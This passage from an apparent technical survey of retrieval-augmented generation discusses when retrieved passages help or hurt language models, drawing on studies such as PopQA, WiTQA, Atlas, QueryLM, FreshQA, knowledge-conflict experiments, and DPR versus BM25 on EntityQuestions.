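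A system that used the paragraph whenever it contained the answer and otherwise relied on memory would score 0.42 × 84 + 0.58 × 22, or about 48%. The remaining three points of the 51% come from questions that the model answered correctly with a paragraph that lacked the answer, or incorrectly with a paragraph that contained it.

Mallen and colleagues show examples of retrieved paragraphs that led a model to a wrong answer, and most of these paragraphs are about the wrong subject. Without retrieval, davinci-003 named the director of *Black* correctly. When Contriever returned the article on Noel Black, an American director, the model answered "Noel Black". The model also correctly identified Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter without retrieval, but answered incorrectly when given a paragraph about a mathematician with the same name.

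A few of the changes are artifacts of scoring. When asked who produced *The Faculty*, davinci-003 named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez without the retrieved paragraph, but only Avellan with it. This counts as harm because the accepted answers include only Rodriguez. The model also placed Pierre, the capital of South Dakota, in France at first. After reading about an American basketball player called Pierre, it answered "the United States" and was marked correct.

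### Retrieving only below a popularity threshold

Since the model does well from memory on popular subjects, Mallen and colleagues tried retrieving only for less popular ones, a method they call Adaptive Retrieval. For each relationship type, they used three-quarters of PopQA to find the page-view threshold that gave the highest accuracy. On the remaining quarter, the system retrieved if the subject had fewer views than the threshold and otherwise answered from memory. They repeated this with 100 random splits and averaged the scores.

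The best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike. It combined Contriever with GenRead, a method in which the model writes its own passage before answering, so the 51% in the worked example isn't exactly the highest accuracy it could reach. Small models gained little because they answered so poorly from memory that the best threshold had them retrieve for almost every question. With BM25, davinci-003 retrieved for only 40% of the questions.

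The rule also saves money. Running davinci-003 cost $0.46 per 1,000 questions from memory and $3.08 with Contriever's paragraphs, mostly because the prompts were longer. Selective retrieval roughly halved the cost. On EntityQuestions, another Wikidata-based test set with few popular subjects, it reduced the cost by 15% but didn't improve accuracy.

Such a rule is easy to apply to PopQA because each question has one subject with a known Wikidata entry and one of 16 relationships, and the thresholds come from questions of the same kind. For a question typed by a user, a system would first have to identify the subject and the threshold that applies.

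### Famous subjects with obscure facts

Even famous people have obscure facts, and page views don't distinguish these from well-known ones. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, therefore built WiTQA, which has 14,837 questions covering 32 relationship types. For each question, they counted how often the subject appears in facts extracted from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, and how often it appears there with the relationship the question asks about. They also attached a supporting passage to each question so they could run an oracle test.

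They tested ten models, from the 60-million-parameter Flan-T5-small to GPT-4. Accuracy from memory rose consistently with both counts but not with page views. Every model improved when given the supporting passage, and even Flan-T5-small reached 78.1%. The small and medium models gained as much as 49.2% when given a single passage from a real retriever, while the larger ones gained little and sometimes did worse than when they answered from memory.

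Retrieval can lead a model to a wrong answer about a famous subject. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that George H. W. Bush attended Yale. When BM25 returned a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, GPT-3.5 changed its answer to Texas A&M.

Maekawa and colleagues split the questions at the median of each count (12 for the subject and 5 for the subject with the relationship). The retrievers did worst on questions about well-documented subjects with a rarely mentioned relationship. The retrieved passage contained the answer to fewer than 60% of these questions, because few of the many passages that mention the subject also mention the fact. GPT-4 and the larger Llama 2 models matched or beat BM25 on these questions from memory. BM25 clearly helped all the models only when both counts were low.

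But this depends on the retriever. In all four groups, GTR and BGE, two dense retrievers whose training included questions about Wikipedia, found the answer more often than any model produced it from memory. There is less reason to skip the search when a system has a good retriever for its corpus.

The prompt may also have exaggerated the harm. It told the models to answer the question given the context and didn't mention their own knowledge. The GPT models often followed this instruction by replying that the context did not provide the information, which scored zero even when they could have answered from memory. Still, on-topic passages without the answer also lowered GPT-4's score in Ren and colleagues' experiments, where the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge.

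Maekawa and colleagues also tested a threshold rule, this time with both counts, and tuned it on half of the questions. It improved on the better of the two fixed strategies by 10.1% for GPT-3.5 and 8.1% for GPT-4. GPT-4 used BM25 for 27.7% of the questions, compared with 43.0% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

### Passages with too little information

Recall@1 counts a paragraph as useful if it contains the answer string. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a better criterion, calling a set of passages sufficient for a question if someone could give a plausible answer from the information in them. This definition needs no reference answer, so a system can apply it while running, but sufficient passages can therefore be wrong.

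Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the difference between relevance and sufficiency with a question about the laboratory whose Room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining what the error means and why it occurs is as relevant as one that places Room 404 at CERN, but only the second is sufficient to answer the question.

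Human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels, while checking whether the passages contained the reference answer matched only 81%. The table shows how four models did on the same 115 questions. The remaining answers are refusals, such as "I don't know".

| Model | Right, sufficient passages | Wrong, sufficient passages | Right, insufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages |
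|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 34.6 |

When the passages were sufficient, the three strongest models were right more than 80% of the time. When they were insufficient, all four models refused at least half of the questions, but Gemini still gave a wrong answer to 40%. Each column covers only 52 or 63 questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

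In their larger tests, Joren and colleagues used 452 questions about changing facts from FreshQA and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose questions often need several pieces of evidence. The passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions. The strongest models still correctly answered between 35% and 62% of questions with insufficient passages. In some cases they had the answer in memory or guessed between two options. In others they combined the passage with memory, for example when the passage listed a film's actresses and the question asked about the one who had played a certain role in *Married... with Children*. A system that refused to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would give none of these correct answers.

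Insufficient passages can also make a model less likely to abstain. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. Questions for which a search finds too little are probably harder than average, but a 56-point increase is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

### Smaller gains for stronger models

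If retrieval mainly fills gaps in memory, its benefit should shrink as models come to know more. Ren and colleagues saw this on TriviaQA. Retrieved passages raised LLaMA2 7B from 48.8% to 58.6% but lowered GPT-4 from 75.8% to 69.0%, even with the better of their two search methods. They read the answers that had turned from right to wrong and found that in many cases the model had copied an error from the passages.

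PopQA, WiTQA and TriviaQA all draw on Wikipedia or suit it well, but a real system may have to search a much messier collection. *RAG in the Wild* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used a store of 1.4 trillion tokens from ten sources, including PubMed, GitHub, books and general web pages. It tested seven models on six test sets, with five retrieved passages per question. On the social science questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 59.8% to 70.2%, while GPT-4o's went from 90.0% to 89.1%. GPT-4o's score changed by about a point or less in every part of MMLU.

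The exception was the deliberately difficult SimpleQA, where retrieval from all ten sources helped every model, including GPT-4o, whose score rose by 35%. Xu and colleagues report relative changes, which can be very large when the starting score is low. Llama 3.1 8B's score grew by about 3,300%, which is possible only if it started below 3%. The effect also depended on the source. GPT-4o's SimpleQA score rose by 24% with only Wikipedia and fell by 25% with only PubMed.

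In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten medical question sets, using four retrievers and four collections of text. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 86.4% without retrieval and between 82.3% and 86.9% with it.

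On questions with free-form answers, the largest average gain from retrieval was 1.2 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording a model reproduces in the same order. Average scores were only about 13 to 15 out of 100, with or without retrieval. Two doctors can give the same advice in different words, so I would not expect ROUGE-L to detect a real improvement in correctness. The multiple-choice results are more informative than these small gains.

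Nourbakhsh and colleagues then tried to separate the search from the reading. They selected 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which a language model judged that every retriever's documents contained enough information. In a second test they mixed in 20 unrelated documents. The table gives the accuracy with BM25.

| Model | From memory | Sufficient documents | Plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
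| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

They conclude that the main bottleneck is how poorly the models use evidence. The middle column supports this for the Qwen models, which gained nothing from documents that apparently answered the question. But Llama 3.1 70B gained 25 points, so not all the models have this weakness. With only 100 questions, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

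The results in the last column are stranger, because all five models scored below the 33% or so expected from guessing at random among three answers. Distraction alone shouldn't push a model below chance. The models may have fallen back on one answer, such as "maybe", or stopped answering in the required form. In Ren and colleagues' test, ten random Wikipedia passages hardly affected GPT-4, so I'd be cautious about assuming stronger models would do this badly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues note that they tested no leading closed model.

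### Deciding whether to search

A system should search only when retrieval is likely to beat its memory, which varies by question. Popularity thresholds work as well as they do because popularity mainly indicates how good the model's memory is. However, popularity doesn't indicate when the retriever will return text about the wrong person with the same name, such as another Michael Shelley.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model whether it can answer. Ren and colleagues did this on Natural Questions, and GPT-4 gave up on only 15.2% of the questions, although it got 65.4% wrong when made to answer them all. Its judgement was somewhat informative, since it was right on 39% of the questions it had said it could answer and, by my calculation from their figures, on about 9% of the others. But a system that searched only when GPT-4 gave up would skip the search for most of the questions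 that needed one.

Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, asked models whether they needed to retrieve text to answer 1,271 questions about recent events, obscure facts and invented personal diaries, all of which GPT-4 had failed to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 said yes for 49.3% of the questions, and GPT-4 for 67.6% of a smaller sample. Much smaller models did better, with 94.1% for the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. That may show only that Phi-2 tends to say yes, since a model that always did so would score 100% on these questions.

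Zhang and colleagues got much better results by adding the current date and four example questions to the prompt. Two of the examples needed a search and two didn't. GPT-3.5 then requested retrieval for 86.3% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 35.8%, close to the 38.2% it scored when it always retrieved. GPT-4 reached 46.4%, about the same as its score with constant retrieval. The models were better at detecting when they lacked recent news than when they lacked an obscure fact, presumably because a phrase like "last week" shows that a question is about recent events.

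Choosing where to search is harder still. Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to pick one of the ten sources or no retrieval at all. The systems that followed these choices often did worse than one that searched everything, and sometimes worse than one that never searched. Letting the models reason first or using a larger model hardly helped. Xu and colleagues ran this test only on MMLU and a harder version of it, where retrieval helped the stronger models little.

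A system can also search first and then decide whether to answer. Joren and colleagues combined a label for whether the passages contained enough information to answer with the model's own estimate that its answer was right, and had the system refuse when the combined score was low. Among the questions it did answer, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% compared with using the model's confidence alone, although it gave no improvement for Gemma on MuSiQue. This method always requires a search, but it can use the retrieved passages to decide.

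A system can also search again when the passages are insufficient. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that breaks a complex query into parts and keeps searching until it has sufficient context to answer.

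## Small models with a replaceable index: Atlas and QueryLM

In the PopQA and WiTQA experiments, researchers added retrieved passages to models trained to predict text without search. Much of that training goes toward storing facts the models could look up. Two teams instead trained small models to use retrieved text from an early stage, to find out how far retrieval can make up for a model's small size. One team also replaced the index to see whether the answers would reflect changes in the facts.

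### How Atlas trains its retriever and reader together

In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) built systems whose readers have 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Each reader is a T5 model with the Fusion-in-Decoder design, and the retriever starts out as Contriever, which Mallen and colleagues also used.

Training a retriever is difficult because a question usually comes with an answer but no label for the passages that support it. Atlas gets this information from the reader. The retriever first picks its top K passages and turns their scores s into probabilities:

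$$p_{\text{retr}}(d_k\mid q)=\frac{\exp(s(d_k,q)/\theta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s(d_j,q)/\theta)}$$

Here q is the question, d<sub>k</sub> is a passage and θ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top scores. The reader then computes how probable the correct answer a is after each passage, and dividing by the total gives a target for the retriever:

$$p_k=\frac{p_{\text{LM}}(a\mid d_k,q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_{\text{LM}}(a\mid d_j,q)}$$

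Suppose the retriever gives three passages probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reader assigns "jet-black" a probability of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 after reading each one. Dividing the reader's probabilities by their sum gives targets of 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125, so training raises the second passage's score and lowers the other two. Izacard and colleagues tried three other ways of using the reader's output and found no consistent difference.

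This method needs only a query and the text that should follow, so it also works in pretraining, before the system has seen any questions. A program hides 15% of a text, the retriever searches with the remaining words, and the reader fills the gaps using 20 retrieved passages. The program removes the original text from the search results so that the reader can't copy the missing words.

Every change to the passage encoder makes the stored vectors slightly out of date. Recomputing the vectors for 37 million Wikipedia passages every 1,000 steps added about 30% to the computation needed for pretraining. When fine-tuning on a few examples, Izacard and colleagues avoided recomputing the vectors by updating only the question encoder.

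"Atlas: Few-shot Learning with Retrieval Augmented Language Models" measured the effect of each part of training, using a reader with 3 billion parameters and 64 training questions from Natural Questions. The closed-book model scored 6.5%, and a model given retrieved passages only during fine-tuning scored 9.0%. Adding passages to pretraining, with the retriever frozen, raised the score to 39.9%, and training the retriever as well raised it to 45.0%. So most of the gain came from the reader learning to use passages. With 1,024 training questions, training the retriever during pretraining made no difference.

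### 11 billion parameters against 540 billion

With 64 examples, the largest Atlas scored 42.4% on the standard Natural Questions test, while Google's PaLM, answering from memory, scored 39.6%. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as this Atlas model. Atlas also scored higher on TriviaQA's official test set, with 84.7% to PaLM's 81.4%.

Atlas's 2.8-point lead over PaLM on Natural Questions is weak evidence that it answers more questions correctly. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas on the 64 examples, while PaLM only had them in its prompt. When Kamalloo and colleagues later marked answers by hand, much larger leads that fine-tuned systems held under exact match disappeared. But even equal accuracy would mean that Atlas matched PaLM with a fiftieth of its parameters.

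As with Fusion-in-Decoder, the parameter count leaves out the index. Atlas searched Wikipedia and 350 million passages from the web. The text alone takes 130 GB, compared with about 22 GB for the reader's weights at two bytes each, and the passage vectors take additional space. PaLM's weights would take about 1,080 GB at the same precision and must be in fast memory whenever the model runs, while Atlas's text can be stored on disk.

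### Replacing the index

To test whether Atlas could handle changing facts, Izacard and colleagues collected questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which team the footballer Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal in 2017, Everton in 2020). They fine-tuned Atlas and a closed-book T5 of the same size on 248 of the questions with their 2017 answers, then tested both models on 806 others. The table gives exact-match percentages.

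| System, trained on 2017 answers | Gives the 2017 answer | Gives the 2020 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book T5 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| Atlas with a 2017 index | 57.7 | 1.5 |
| Atlas with a 2020 index | 10.2 | 53.1 |

Replacing the index changed Atlas's answers without any change to its weights. Lewis, Perez and colleagues had found the same when they replaced RAG's index and asked it about world leaders, but this test is larger and includes a closed-book model for comparison. That model, T5, answered only 3.6% of the test questions correctly for 2020, even after Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2020 answers. Fine-tuning on other footballers' moves does not teach a model where Walcott went, and T5's pretraining text was older than the changes.

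When Atlas was fine-tuned on 2017 answers and given the 2020 index, it still gave the 2017 answer to 10.2% of the questions. Fine-tuning it on 2020 answers instead reduced this to 3.5%, so part of the problem seems to be that the 2017 examples taught it to prefer older facts. Wikipedia articles also list a player's former clubs, so the model has to work out which club is current.

A newer index can lower a test score. On Natural Questions, the fully trained Atlas scored 64.0% with Wikipedia from December 2018 and 59.6% with Wikipedia from December 2021. The questions and their listed answers date from around 2018. For example, the listed answer to when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022.

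### QueryLM: search inside the pretraining text

Atlas needs a special architecture and searches once, using the question as its query. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary language models, called QueryLM, to write their own queries, by putting searches into the pretraining text. They prepared the text as follows:

1. A strong model, GLM-5.2, read 10,000 Wikipedia articles and marked places where a search could help predict the next fact, such as a name or date. It then wrote a query for each place from only the text before it, so the query was unlikely to contain the answer.
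2. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, on these examples and had it add queries to the whole corpus.
3. BM25 searched 134 million web documents for each query, and a program kept the sentences that shared the most keywords with it.
4. The program discarded searches whose results had too few words in common with the text that followed.

A training text might therefore read "Dante Alighieri was born in", then a query about his birth, then a search result, then "May 1265". The model learns to predict the original words and the query, but not the search result:

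$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\notin R}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

R is the set of positions that hold search results, and x<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything before token t, including any results. The model can use a result to predict "May 1265", but training does not reward it for reproducing the result. This should reduce the pressure to memorise the date, since the date is already in the context when the model predicts it.

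QueryLM seems to store fewer facts than conventional models. After further training on conversations that included searches, the 3.3-billion-parameter version answered 5.0% of questions correctly without search, compared with 15.4% for a conventional model of the same size.

### Which comparisons match for compute

A 400-million-parameter QueryLM with web search averaged 24.8% over eight question sets. SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 23.6% without search, although its pretraining took about 6,700 times as much computation.

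QueryLM and SmolLM3 differ in size, training data, compute and access to search, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of search-based pretraining. The comparison does show that a very small model with a search engine can compete with a much larger one that answers from memory. That result depends heavily on PopQA, where QueryLM led by 37.3% to 20.3%. SmolLM3 was ahead on five of the eight sets, and without PopQA it would lead on average by 24.0% to 23.0%.

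The 400 million figure excludes lookup tables with another 441 million parameters, and the 6,700 ratio excludes the computation needed to add the searches. At two operations per weight per token, a 4-billion-parameter annotator would need about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to read the 6.8 billion tokens of original text, more than the 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> that trained the 400-million model. Including those operations would reduce the ratio to roughly 2,400, which is still very large, and one annotated corpus can serve many models.

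To test the method fairly, Ponkshe and colleagues trained a conventional model of each size with the same pretraining compute. The conventional models saw more original text because none of their compute went to queries and results. All models in the table could use web search. The last two columns give scores after fine-tuning on a mixture with many search examples.

| Size | Conventional, pretrained only | QueryLM, pretrained only | Conventional, fine-tuned | QueryLM, fine-tuned |
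|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5 | 24.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9 | 32.0 | 36.9 | 39.4 |

Before fine-tuning, QueryLM led the conventional models by 8 to 17 points, but those models had not been trained on text containing searches. One 400-million-parameter conventional model, given about ten times the usual training, scored 11.5% from memory but 8.6% with Wikipedia passages found by BM25. After fine-tuning, QueryLM's lead was between 2.5 and 3.8 points, a better estimate of the benefit of introducing search during pretraining. When each question got only one search, the fine-tuned 3.3-billion-parameter models tied at about 37%, so the benefit may disappear as models grow.

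Ponkshe and colleagues also report that, before fine-tuning, the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM matches or beats the conventional 3.3-billion-parameter model. This is more impressive because the larger model used about five times as much compute. After fine-tuning, the larger model was slightly ahead on average, 36.9% to 36.0%.

### Facts that change after training

A language model cannot supply a fact that changed after its training text was collected unless it is retrained, even if it is larger or recalls better. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) measured this with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions whose listed answers the researchers update regularly. Some questions have answers that never change, some have answers that change over several years (how many models Tesla sells), and some have answers that change within a year or so (Brad Pitt's latest film). A fourth type has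 a false premise, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

The models tested had between 770 million and 540 billion parameters. Larger models were not reliably better on questions whose answers change quickly, although they had been on the common facts in earlier experiments.

They then gave GPT-4 the results of a single Google search for each question, sorted from oldest to newest, together with five worked examples. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in April 2023 under a strict standard that gives no credit to answers with any false or outdated claim.

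| Type of question | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3 | 94.4 |
| Slow-changing | 4.0 | 77.6 |
| Fast-changing | 12.0 | 59.2 |
| False premise | 33.9 | 71.0 |
| All | 28.6 | 75.6 |

Search helped with every type of question, but fast-changing facts remained the hardest. The strict standard slightly understates how well GPT-4 answered from memory. GPT-4 often warned that its knowledge ended in September 2021, and answers with this warning earned credit only if the fact had clearly not changed. Under a looser standard that graded only the main answer, search added 31 points instead of 47.

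Later models do better on FreshQA from memory. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56.4% without search, 72.6% with their built-in search tools, and 67% to 68% with two independent search services. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the correct answers have changed and a language model graded the responses. Newer models also have later training cutoffs, so more of the answers are in their weights, but those answers will go out of date too.

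A small model needs more than a good index to answer such questions. On the April 2026 version of FreshQA, the fine-tuned 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM scored 5.6% without search and 25.4% with it, but only 9.8% on questions with fast-changing answers. The conventional model with search scored about the same overall, at 24.2%. Learning to search during pretraining evidently didn't teach QueryLM to tell which result was current.

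Stronger models with search can now answer most simple questions about recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news questions written daily for two weeks. Their average accuracy was 88.1%, and the best models reached about 95%. In 2022, the best retrieval systems scored roughly 60% on a similar test. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) found that even leading models with web search struggle with questions that require more reasoning, mainly because they make reasoning mistakes after the search has found the evidence.

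A model also has to search when it needs to. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of questions outside their memory and only 1% of questions they could already answer. Search raised their accuracy on the outside questions to as much as 83%, compared with 19% to 39% for models without search. This is much better judgement than Ren and colleagues found in GPT-4. But Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing from a search tool.

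### When the text contradicts memory

When a fact has changed, an up-to-date passage will often contradict what the model learned in training, and the model then has to answer from the passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by taking questions that a model answered correctly with a passage and replacing the answer in the passage with another name of the same kind. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

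They measured this tendency with the memorisation ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer and p<sub>s</sub> is the share for which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions in 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

That is close to the real result for a T5 reader fine-tuned on Natural Questions. Its ratio was 29.5% on its training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but 1.5% on questions with new answers. The model was mostly repeating answers from fine-tuning, so the test is weaker evidence about facts learned in pretraining. On the two groups with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter version.

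Longpre and colleagues traced much of this to the passages used in training. Their reader trained with one retrieved passage per question, which often lacked the answer, so it learned that it could ignore the text. Readers trained with better retrievers had lower ratios. To correct this, they added altered passages to the training set and labeled the substitute as the right answer. The ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with new answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model had also become better at reading.

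Reading many passages has a similar effect. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that Fusion-in-Decoder, trained with multiple passages, had memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. Atlas also uses a Fusion-in-Decoder reader, which probably helps explain why its answers changed so readily when its index changed.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether QueryLM would follow a passage even when the passage was wrong. They took 1,000 facts from the pretraining corpus and had another model edit the evidence to support a false value, for example changing Albert Einstein's birth year from 1879 to 1889. They measured the log-probability of the true value minus that of the false one. For the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter models, this margin was slightly positive without evidence. With false evidence, it fell to −0.82 for the conventional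 model and −1.47 for QueryLM, which means QueryLM gave the false value about four times the probability of the true one.

QueryLM also responded more strongly to true evidence, with a margin of 0.82 compared with 0.35. Before fine-tuning, a conventional model with the evidence at the start of its text followed false evidence about as much as QueryLM did, so the difference depends on fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

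Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and tried to keep facts out of the weights. Before pretraining, a program replaced most names in the corpus with placeholders such as PERSON184. When the model is used, the program does the same to each question and its passages, then restores the names in the answer. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 3.9% right on a closed-book test of simple facts, compared with 34.7% for an ordinary model with the same training budget. With Wikipedia passages retrieved by BM25, a version trained on more text scored 44.9% on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7% for its ordinary counterpart. It also declined to answer 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the ordinary model.

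These models are small and had very little pretraining, and the paper's main experiments tested retrieval with missing evidence but not false evidence. The design suggests that such a model could not detect a false passage, because "the United States declared war on Taiwan" and "the United States declared war on Germany" look alike once placeholders have replaced the names.

Some reliance on memory therefore protects a model against bad text. When Longpre and colleagues made passages absurd by replacing a date or number with a name, their original reader still gave the remembered answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They noted that this behavior might accidentally protect somewhat against false documents planted in an index. Training a model to trust its passages probably weakens that protection.

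Whether a model should trust its memory or a retrieved passage depends on the fact. Walcott's club changed, so the newer passage is right, but Einstein's birth year did not, so a passage that gives 1889 is wrong. A passage's source and date might help a model decide whether to trust it. Vu and colleagues included both with each search result, but removing them lowered GPT-4's accuracy by less than one point. Google's ranking had presumably already filtered out many unreliable pages, so this result doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have judged a planted page.

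## Keyword search against dense retrieval: EntityQuestions

A reader can only use the passages its retriever finds. Early dense retrievers did far worse than BM25 on very simple questions about little-known people and places, even though results on other questions made it look as if dense retrieval would replace keyword search. In Ren and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, for example, a dense retriever found the answer far more often than BM25 did.

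### How DPR learned to match questions with passages

The dense retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues built is usually called DPR, for Dense Passage Retriever. Its question encoder and passage encoder both start as copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They are then trained on questions paired with passages that answer them, with 58,880 pairs for Natural Questions.

The encoders also need to see wrong passages, or they could give every pair a high score. DPR gets most of these from the training batch, the group of 128 pairs that the computer processes together. For each question, the passages belonging to the other 127 questions serve as wrong answers. With B pairs in the batch, training tries to reduce the following loss for question i:

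$$L_i=-\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q_i,p_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\text{sim}(q_i,p_j)}}$$

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and a question scores 5 with its own passage and 3 and 1 with the other two. The fraction is 148.4/(148.4 + 20.1 + 2.7), or 0.87, and the loss is 0.14. If all three scores were equal, the loss would be 1.10. Training reduces the loss by raising the question's score with its own passage and lowering the others.

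Retrieval accuracy depends heavily on which wrong passages the encoders are trained on. With seven wrong passages per question drawn from anywhere in the training set, the top 20 retrieved passages contained the answer for 63.1% of development questions. Drawing the seven from the same batch raised this to 69.1%, and drawing 127 from the batch raised it to 73.0%. Karpukhin and colleagues then added, for each question, a passage that BM25 had ranked highly but that lacked the answer, raising the figure to 78.0%. Such a passage shares words with the question, so the encoders have to learn something beyond word overlap.

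The table shows recall@20 on the test questions, the share of questions for which at least one of the top 20 passages contains the answer. One version of DPR was trained on each dataset separately, and another on all of them except SQuAD.

| Dataset | BM25 | DPR, trained on this dataset | DPR, trained on four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
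| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 79.8 | 89.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 63.2 | 51.6 |

DPR beat keyword search by 9 to 19 points on the first four datasets but did worse on SQuAD. SQuAD's question writers could see a Wikipedia paragraph as they wrote and tended to reuse its words, which helps keyword search. SQuAD also covers only about 500 articles, so it gives a dense retriever a narrow set of training examples.

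The two methods also failed on different questions. BM25 answered a question about the body of water between England and Ireland with a passage about British Cycling that repeated both names, while DPR found the article on the Irish Sea. When the question was who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 found a passage that names the actor, Paul Kaye, but DPR returned the biography of Pål Sverre Hagen, a Norwegian actor who played Thor Heyerdahl.

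### Where was Arve Furset born?

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, tested whether failures like the last one were common. They chose 24 relationships from Wikidata, such as place of birth and spouse, and wrote a question template for each, such as "Where was [E] born?", where E is the entity (the person or thing the question is about). They filled each template with up to 1,000 facts, each supported by a sentence in Wikipedia. On the resulting test set, EntityQuestions, keyword search does better than DPR, reversing DPR's earlier lead.

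| Questions | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6 | 48.1 | 89.7 |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Where is the headquarter of [E]? | 70.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7 | 77.8 | 73.0 |

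These figures are also recall@20 percentages. BM25 scores higher on Natural Questions here than in the earlier table, probably because the two teams ran different BM25 programs. DPR trained on Natural Questions beat BM25 on only three of the 24 relationships. The gaps were largest for questions about people. BM25 led by 66 points on "Who is [E]'s child?"

Arve Furset is a Norwegian jazz musician born in Askvoll, in western Norway. When DPR was asked where he was born, its top-ranked passage was about Gard Agdi, a figure in Norse legend. The next two were about a legendary queen called Yrsa and a Norwegian sailor known as Arvid Noe. So DPR's vector for the question seems to have reflected a Scandinavian name, and perhaps a birth, but not which person the question was about.

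BM25 has no such trouble because it gives rare words more weight. Suppose that *Furset* occurs in five of the 21 million passages and *born* in two million. The IDF formula gives them weights of 15.2 and 2.4, so a passage with the surname will outrank nearly every passage without it. All five passages then fit in the top 20, and BM25 succeeds if any of them gives his birthplace.

Keyword search loses its advantage if the question leaves out the name. Someone who has forgotten it might ask for a Scandinavian pianist who makes records. Wikipedia describes Furset as a Norwegian composer, jazz musician (piano, keyboards) and music producer, without using the words "Scandinavian", "pianist" or "records". A dense retriever can match the question to this description by meaning, but it will also match many other Norwegian musicians.

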